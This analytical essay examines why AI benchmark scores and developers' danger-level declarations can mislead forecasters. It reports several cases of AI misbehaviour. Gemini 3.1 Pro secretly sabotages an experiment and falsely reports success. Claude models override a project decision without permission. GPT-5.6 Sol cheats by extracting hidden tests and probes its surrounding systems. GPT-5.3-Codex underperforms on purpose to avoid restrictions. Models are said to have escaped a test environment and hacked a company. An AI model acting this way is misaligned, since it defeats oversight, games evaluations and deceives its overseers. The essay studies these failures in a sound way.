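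Later Claude models do not show a simple trend. In its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic finds that the model reasoned about being tested about as often as Opus 4.5 did, and that this reasoning moderately affected its behaviour, mainly whether it cooperated with misuse. The system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives two possible explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. Or it might recognise harmful requests partly by asking whether they are tests, in which case the same caution would protect real users, and suppressing this reasoning would make the model look worse than it is.

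For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that the model mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, another recent model. Results from Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that they were wrong.

Differences between developers can be larger. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through a new scenario 20 times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5, while no model from another developer did so in more than 2. Sonnet 4.5's rates ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the test, so a model's rate on one test is weak evidence of how often it recognises tests in general.

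### Tests and stories in the training data

Developers try to keep published tests out of training by excluding files that contain canary strings, unique sequences of characters that test makers add for this purpose. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that every fixed public data set in its alignment assessment had these strings, and that it built no near copies of those tests for training. It also generated many new scenarios for each round of testing. It cites Goodhart's law as the reason, since it expects tests to predict behaviour less well when they closely resemble the training data.

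Canary strings help developers filter out of training data only the text that contains them. A news article about a model that blackmailed an engineer describes the test scenario but usually has no string. What a model would learn from such an article is hard to predict. It might learn that blackmail is the wrong answer, or that AI systems in this position commit blackmail. Researchers call the second possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

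OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on this question. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training on tasks. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. One had midtraining on 230,000 documents, such as stories and mock news articles, in which an AI system chooses the right action. Another had midtraining on the same number of documents in which the AI chooses the wrong one. The third had no midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, because that might have made the comparison less clear.

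On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences faded on tests less similar to the documents. On five of seven chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad examples did about equally well. On tests with tools and longer tasks, the averages of all three versions did not differ significantly. OpenAI calls these early negative results, and they concern one kind of document and one size of model.

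The blackmail test was a partial exception. The version trained on good examples did better on it than the version trained on bad ones, but both did substantially better than the version trained without such documents, so even stories about AI systems that behave badly seem to have improved the score. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model. It also acknowledges that such training might make models more aware of tests rather than better behaved. If so, articles about a test could reduce a model's misbehaviour on it even if they don't give the right answer.

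### Whether a zero can be real

A score of zero may still be accurate, and Anthropic's own work offers good evidence of real improvement. Besides the advice data, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, many of which involved ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later training and extended to the wider assessment.

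OpenAI used a similar amount of text but did not get this wider benefit. Several differences might explain why. Anthropic's documents described the character of the model it was training, while OpenAI's were about AI systems in general. Anthropic also rewarded harmless behaviour in later training, a step OpenAI deliberately left out. The blackmail score improved in both companies' experiments, so nobody could have told from that score alone which company's model behaved better.

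New scenarios are a more direct check. Lynch and colleagues ran one 20 times per model, in which the model works as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team plans to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has already objected twice, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted its right to post messages. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the approved files with zeros so that the experiment would seem to run but change nothing. It then reported that the experiment had run successfully, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

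Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in one. The other ten models, including five Claude models, never did. The Claude results are what one would expect if those models had really improved, but zero interference in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

In 39 of their 100 runs, however, the Claude models blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team about it. Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the older suite, did this in 8 of its 20 runs. Openly overriding a decision is less alarming than secret sabotage, and some readers may sympathise with the objection. But a company that wants an agent to accept its decisions would learn nothing about this behaviour from a zero on the blackmail test.

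Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models, because they searched for failures and adjusted this scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that did well here might have failed in a different version. In another scenario from the same search, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways, helping a company founder mislead investors in one run and leaking his files to warn them in another.

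Their data also suggests that evaluation awareness does not always make a model look better. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it suspected a test, and in 4 of the other 8. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that suspicion improved the model's behaviour. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5 raises the possibility that earlier models recognised the fiction and "played along". If so, the high blackmail rates of 2025 overstated the danger, and part of the later fall came from models that stopped treating the test as a story. By the time it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic no longer relied on the suite as its main evidence about this kind of behaviour, because the tests produced so much evaluation awareness.

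## Raising capability scores without raising capability

Developers usually want capability scores to rise, unlike misbehaviour rates, which they want to fall. A score can rise without any change in the model's abilities if the developer publishes only the best score from many variants, the model saw the answers in training, testers switch to a harness that suits it better, or the model cheats during the test. Most of this requires no intent to mislead. Models have often improved over the same period too, so it is hard to tell how much of a rise reflects better abilities.

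### The best of many variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by how much people like their answers. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Journalists and AI companies follow the ranking closely, and prediction markets use it to settle bets.

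*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the leaderboard using records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The leaderboard let developers test variants in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers also sampled contests on the site from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

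If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, each measured score would be the same true score plus noise. The chance that the noise in one score is less than 1.95 standard deviations above zero would be about 97.4%, but the chance that this holds for all 27 would be 0.974^27, or about one half. On average, the highest of the 27 scores would be 2.0 standard deviations above the true score.

To see how much this could change a score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the leaderboard twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

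LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins for the identical models overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only its highest score benefits from exactly this noise. The more important disagreement is about its size. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but describe its result in two ways, as a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants and as a gain of about 100 points from 10. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Each figure implies a different standard deviation, and so a different advantage for a developer with 27 variants:

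| Basis | Implied standard deviation | Advantage from 27 variants |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena's estimate | 5 points | 10 points |
| The identical models, if their margins are 95% intervals | 11 points | 22 points |
| Simulation, 50 points from 20 variants | 27 points | 54 points |
| Simulation, 100 points from 10 variants | 65 points | 130 points |

The two lower figures are more credible estimates of luck because they are based on how precisely the leaderboard measures a model. Even 10 or 20 points can matter for a question about which company will be first.

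The error from choosing a variant that scored well partly by luck also shrinks as new votes arrive. It halves if a score combines 3,000 votes from before the developer chose the variant with 3,000 from afterwards. For models released after more than 10 parallel tests, LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. It also said that any developer may test variants if capacity allows.

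When a developer chooses a model variant because it suits the leaderboard's visitors, collecting fresh votes does not remove the effect of that choice. LMArena sees this as a benefit because the benchmark helps developers find their best model, but the model those visitors prefer may not be the most capable one. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so this result is only indirect evidence about the leaderboard.

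### Remembered answers and faulty tests

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real bugs in open-source software. A model reads a bug description and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model cannot see. Programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular human fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one case, the tests could pass only if the model had created a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the problem description. Other tests checked for features missing from the description.

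OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed these and solved the rest would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

While these faults lower scores, contamination raises them. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. OpenAI looked for it by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when GPT-5 gave it only the problem's identifier.

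Contamination can also cancel out the faults, because a model that remembers the human fix already knows what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, and it seemed to know the parameter from the software's release notes. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 percentage points to the score.

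OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training. The audit partly supports this conclusion, because it shows that models had seen some answers, but it does not estimate how many points each model gained from them. It is not evidence that developers cheated, since the benchmark's software projects are public and developers commonly train on public code.

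OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks that are longer and more realistic. It had found fewer signs of contamination in this benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Over eight months, however, the share of tasks solved by the best models rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after another audit. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

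Some of these faults made tasks easier. The engineers most often cited weak tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, for 9.4% of the benchmark. Most of the remaining broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, were unfairly hard. A model that solved every task except these would score about 75%, so a score of 80.3% suggests that the best models passed at least some unfair tasks. They may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or found the answer during the evaluation.

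### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, published two results for OpenAI's new model on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

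The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
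| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI says the higher score better reflects what customers get because its products use the changed settings.

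ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games in it. It is reasonable to test models either with this minimal interface or with the tools their developers provide, because the two tests measure different properties.

A forecasting question has to specify one of them. Consider a question on whether GPT-6 Astra will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026:

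| Rule in the resolution criterion | Resolution |
|---|---|
| The score must come from the Standard harness | No |
| The score must come from the Provider Adapter harness | Yes |
| Any score that ARC Prize publishes will count | Yes |
| The rule does not mention a harness | Open to dispute |

Someone who wrote the question when there was only one official harness would have had little reason to name it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses, so naming the leaderboard as the resolution source does not settle which result counts. A threshold of 50% would have avoided the problem, since Astra passed it in both.

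Mixing harnesses also distorts comparisons over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

A developer's own harness does not always produce the higher score. The non-profit Center for AI Safety ran several models on SWE-bench Pro in one plain harness. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 37.4% there and 52.1% in OpenAI's Codex harness, while the largest version gained only about 4 points from Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the plain harness, more than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

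### Cheating during the test

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. It then estimates the task length, measured in human time, at which the model would succeed half the time. A horizon of four hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours, though the model itself may need much less time or much more.

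In June 2026, METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in its usual harness (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

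METR had to decide how to score these attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cases of cheating. The table shows its success rate under three scoring rules, followed by the horizon METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol under each.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
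|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

In the example, the model's horizon is shorter than eight hours if cheating counts as failure, and longer under the other two rules. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sometimes too harsh because the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model for finding the answer without doing the work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating can overstate the model's ability, because the model may cheat most on tasks it finds hard.

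The estimates differ so widely partly because the test has few long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours is an extrapolation. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

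METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A bet on whether the horizon would exceed 24 hours would have resolved No under METR's normal rule and Yes under the others.

Models also cheat on SWE-bench Pro. Its bugs have known fixes, which a model can sometimes look up if it has access to the project's later history or the internet. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved the tasks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to the later history and the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog.

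Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points (63%), but the score fell by only 14. If the other successes were unaffected, the model still passed about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up. It may have been able to solve those it passed all along, although it might have remembered some of the answers from training.

Faulty tests can encourage cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a study of cheating on programming problems, reports much higher rates on ambiguous problems, including some where the expected answer was arbitrary. A model that solves such a problem correctly may still fail unless it tampers with the tests or hard-codes the expected outputs. Repairing the tests may therefore eliminate some of what testers count as cheating.

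### How much of the rise is real

One way to tell distortion from progress is to check whether a gain also appears on other tests. The AI developer Poolside did this after a version of its Laguna M.1 model jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, to about 64%, over a weekend of training. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that the team became suspicious because its other benchmarks showed no such jump. The model had learned to find the fixes humans had written in the project history.

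Another way is to close a loophole and measure again. CAIS hid the project history and blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts many of the projects, and its highest scores for the models above were still between 50% and 57%. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) report in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that leading models scored roughly 23% when SWE-bench Pro first appeared. Some of that difference may come from test settings. Scale AI, which made the benchmark, lists GPT-5 at 36.3% on its results page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. Models probably improved a good deal, but less than the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% implies.

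The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 62.7% is stronger evidence, because ARC Prize tested both models with the same harness, on games outside the public set. Since June, METR has also extended its own test with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

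Other independent results show less progress. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than benchmarks do, and that the gap is growing.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that human-level general intelligence in machines is mathematically impossible, and they cite the SWE-bench audit and *The Leaderboard Illusion* to reject benchmark scores as evidence against this view. The audits justify distrust of particular scores, especially small differences between leading models, but they don't explain why scores also rise when testers close loopholes, keep the harness fixed or write new tasks.

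### Questions about dangerous capability

Many tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking exercises, work like the tests above and are affected in the same ways. When a question asks whether any model will reach a certain score on such a test, some practices make a Yes more likely than the model's real ability justifies, and others make a No more likely.

| Practice | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
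| Publishing the highest of many scores | Yes | The score includes good luck |
| Publishing the lowest of many scores | No | The score includes bad luck |
| Training on the exercises or their solutions | Yes | Memory looks like skill |
| Grading with tests that are too strict | No | Working attacks count as failures |
| Using a plain harness | No | Real attackers can use better tools |
| Counting all cheating as failure | No | The model might have succeeded honestly |
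| Counting all cheating as success | Yes | Finding an answer file may be easier than the exercise |

Cheating is a special case because it can require the skill being tested. A model that breaks into the grading system of a hacking exercise has not solved the exercise, but it has shown some hacking skill. Scoring that attempt as zero would hide evidence of a dangerous capability.

The harness matters most when a developer would prefer a low score. A better harness may make a model look too good on a commercial benchmark, but it gives the more relevant score for a dangerous ability, since an attacker can choose whichever harness works best. GPT-5.6 Sol's two results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, 13.3% and 38.3%, would have fallen on either side of a 25% threshold. OpenAI discovered the difference because its staff were puzzled by the low score and looked for a cause. A developer has less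 reason to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous capability, because that is the result it wants.

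## Interpreting thresholds and timing releases around them

Safeguards, delays and legal duties follow only when a developer decides that its model has reached a danger level, and a score on a hacking test is just one of the things the developer considers. The declared level is also an indicator, and often the one that journalists and forecasters follow. A developer can change that level without changing the test, by choosing how to interpret the threshold, when to decide, and which models to release.

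### From a definition to an announcement

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The framework defines neither phrase. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this threshold "pretty vague" and points out that AI could help human hackers enormously before it automates anything.

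Nobody can directly measure whether a model meets that definition, so OpenAI uses proxy tests. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three of them for a coding model released in February 2026. The model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on puzzles from hacking competitions, and scored 90% to its predecessor's 87% on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. The largest difference was on the third test, attacking simulated networks from start to finish, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8.

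These numbers depend on the scoring rule and the choice of scenarios. A model passes a network scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with a 10% chance per attempt would pass 81% of the time. If it had to succeed in half its attempts, it would almost never pass. The lenient rule is reasonable for a dangerous ability, because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI had also just added four scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of those and 10 of the 11 older ones, so its score was 80% instead of the 91% it would have been without the additions.

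A model can also lower its own score. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose in subjects such as biology, and that in some cases its reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A low score from such a model is weak evidence that it is below a threshold. Refusals can also lower scores, so OpenAI counts them as correct answers on its biology tests.

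For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold, but the decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by OpenAI's leadership, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

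OpenAI could reasonably have decided either way on whether to rate GPT-5.3-Codex High. It was the first model to pass all three hacking tests, but OpenAI considers passing them necessary for a High rating, not sufficient. The security company Irregular found that the model succeeded in 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in another test, which required planning an attack in several stages.

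The last step is the announcement, which can give a different impression from the system card. OpenAI wrote in the card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High, but was treating it as High because it could not rule this out. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman posted that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. A forecasting question about whether OpenAI would report a model at High could therefore resolve Yes based on the post, while someone who had bet on No could cite the card.

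### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A High rating in cybersecurity is supposed to trigger several safeguards, some against misuse by users and others against misalignment. The dispute was about the safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research inside the company.

The framework sets out each threshold in a table, with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards:

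| Column | Entry for High in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Risk | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can get past OpenAI's technical controls could undermine its handling of every other risk |
| Safeguards | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy |

Long-range autonomy here means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

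The framework's wording gained legal force a month before the release, when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about whether they do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a High model without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that neither proxy tests nor its experts' judgement had shown this in GPT-5.3-Codex. It had called the framework's wording ambiguous in the system card and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

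The text partly supports each side. The entry for safeguards contains no condition, and elsewhere the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is at High in any category. But the framework lists that passage as a response to long-range autonomy, and the risk column gives autonomy as part of the reason for the safeguards. At least one reader had doubts before the dispute began, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High rating but adds "probably".

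Autonomy matters on either reading. An appendix to the framework lists ways OpenAI could show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is to show that the model cannot act autonomously, and the appendix suggests an evaluation of long-range autonomy as evidence. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluation of this kind and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of computer tasks. In practice, the readings therefore differ on the burden of proof. The Midas Project's reading required OpenAI to show that the model lacked autonomy or that other safeguards were good enough, while OpenAI's own reading allowed it to go ahead as long as it had no evidence that the model was autonomous.

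OpenAI thus applied opposite standards to two abilities of the same model. It treated the hacking ability as present because it could not rule it out, and autonomy as absent because OpenAI had not demonstrated it. There were some signs of autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. This evidence doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have run a serious attack without direction, but it makes it hard to defend a confident claim that the model couldn't.

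OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but only reviewed this activity after the fact. It wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. If the stricter reading was correct, the company had little else that would satisfy it. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

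In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The highest level in OpenAI's framework is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes several experts who thought the models had probably reached this level. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that the flaws used in the attack might not cover "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer when asked whether the models had reached Critical.

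Johnston also returned to the February argument, saying that OpenAI could hardly claim the models lacked long-range autonomy when they had reportedly worked independently for days. This is a fair point about the newer models and the safeguards OpenAI should have had in July, but it does not settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in another model, Astra, which had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before and had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

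For a model at Critical, the framework is stricter and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's pause was substantial but partial. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company restarted that run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

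The public never saw a period in which OpenAI had declared a model Critical but lacked safeguards it considered adequate. A company would time the declaration this way whether it wanted to avoid an embarrassing halt or needed time to check. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had imposed its strictest security on Astra before it was sure of the model's level.

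The date would still have mattered to a forecaster who had to predict the label. A question on whether OpenAI would designate any model Critical by 31 August would have resolved No because the designation came one day after the deadline, although the company had admitted the possibility more than three weeks earlier.

OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards with honeypots built from the test its models had been taking when they attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so its 0% rate, like those on Anthropic's honeypots, may not carry over to situations unlike the tests.

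California eventually acted. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, then sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "one of 80 known incidents", and OpenAI replying that he had singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. A court could decide the case without ruling on which reading of OpenAI's framework was right in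 February.

### Anthropic's changes around ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links dangerous capabilities to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. Two changes to the policy made the decision controversial.

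About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which had required protection against employees who might steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The new version excluded employees with access to systems that process those weights. Anthropic considered the change minor and argued that theft adds little to the risk from amateurs seeking weapons. Critics replied that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exception covered, that attackers often break in through an employee's account, and that a stolen model could spread widely.

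The timing suggests that Anthropic might not have met the earlier standard. But the company may have met it with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or it may have decided while preparing the protections that the old rule was badly designed. Only someone who could inspect its security in early May would know which explanation is right.

The other change concerned the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) recalls that in 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Opus 4 came out under a policy that did not fully define it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed what the levels mean. It also pointed out that the current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4, and it had ruled out Opus 4 needing that standard. Lovely answered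 that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the level, and that these were missing.

Anthropic is right about the thresholds, and Lovely is right about the tests. Anthropic openly dropped the commitment in a marked-up copy of the policy, though the main list of changes did not mention it. The company also rejected the suggestion that it could rewrite the policy at any time, because changes need board approval and consultation with a trust meant to hold the company accountable. That procedure makes a careless change less likely, but the people who run it belong to the organisation the policy is supposed to restrain.

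The 2024 revision also complicates forecasting, because an ASL now describes a set of protections instead of a model. A question about whether Anthropic will announce that a system "is ASL-4" uses the older meaning, so it is unclear how the question should resolve if the company applies ASL-4 protections to a model as a precaution.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This gives Anthropic less reason to avoid declaring a high level, because the declaration is less likely to stop its work. In the numerical model of stakes and gaming, s falls and the indicator becomes more informative. But readers can no longer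 infer from a high level that the company will stop.

### Released models and internal ones

Many forecasting questions count only models that the public can use. These questions are easier to settle because anyone can check a release. But a developer can keep the answer at No by not releasing its strongest model, whatever the reason.

Astra's history shows how much this choice matters. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the first limited release to 3 September.

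| What the question counts | First date on which it could resolve Yes |
|---|---|
| A model that its developer cannot rule out as Critical | 7 August |
| A model that its developer declares Critical | 1 September |
| A Critical model available to selected customers | 3 September |
| A Critical model whose advanced hacking abilities are open to everyone | Not at launch |

OpenAI planned to give those abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more people who defend computer systems. A question that required general availability might stay at No as long as the restrictions lasted, even though employees and testers were using the full model.

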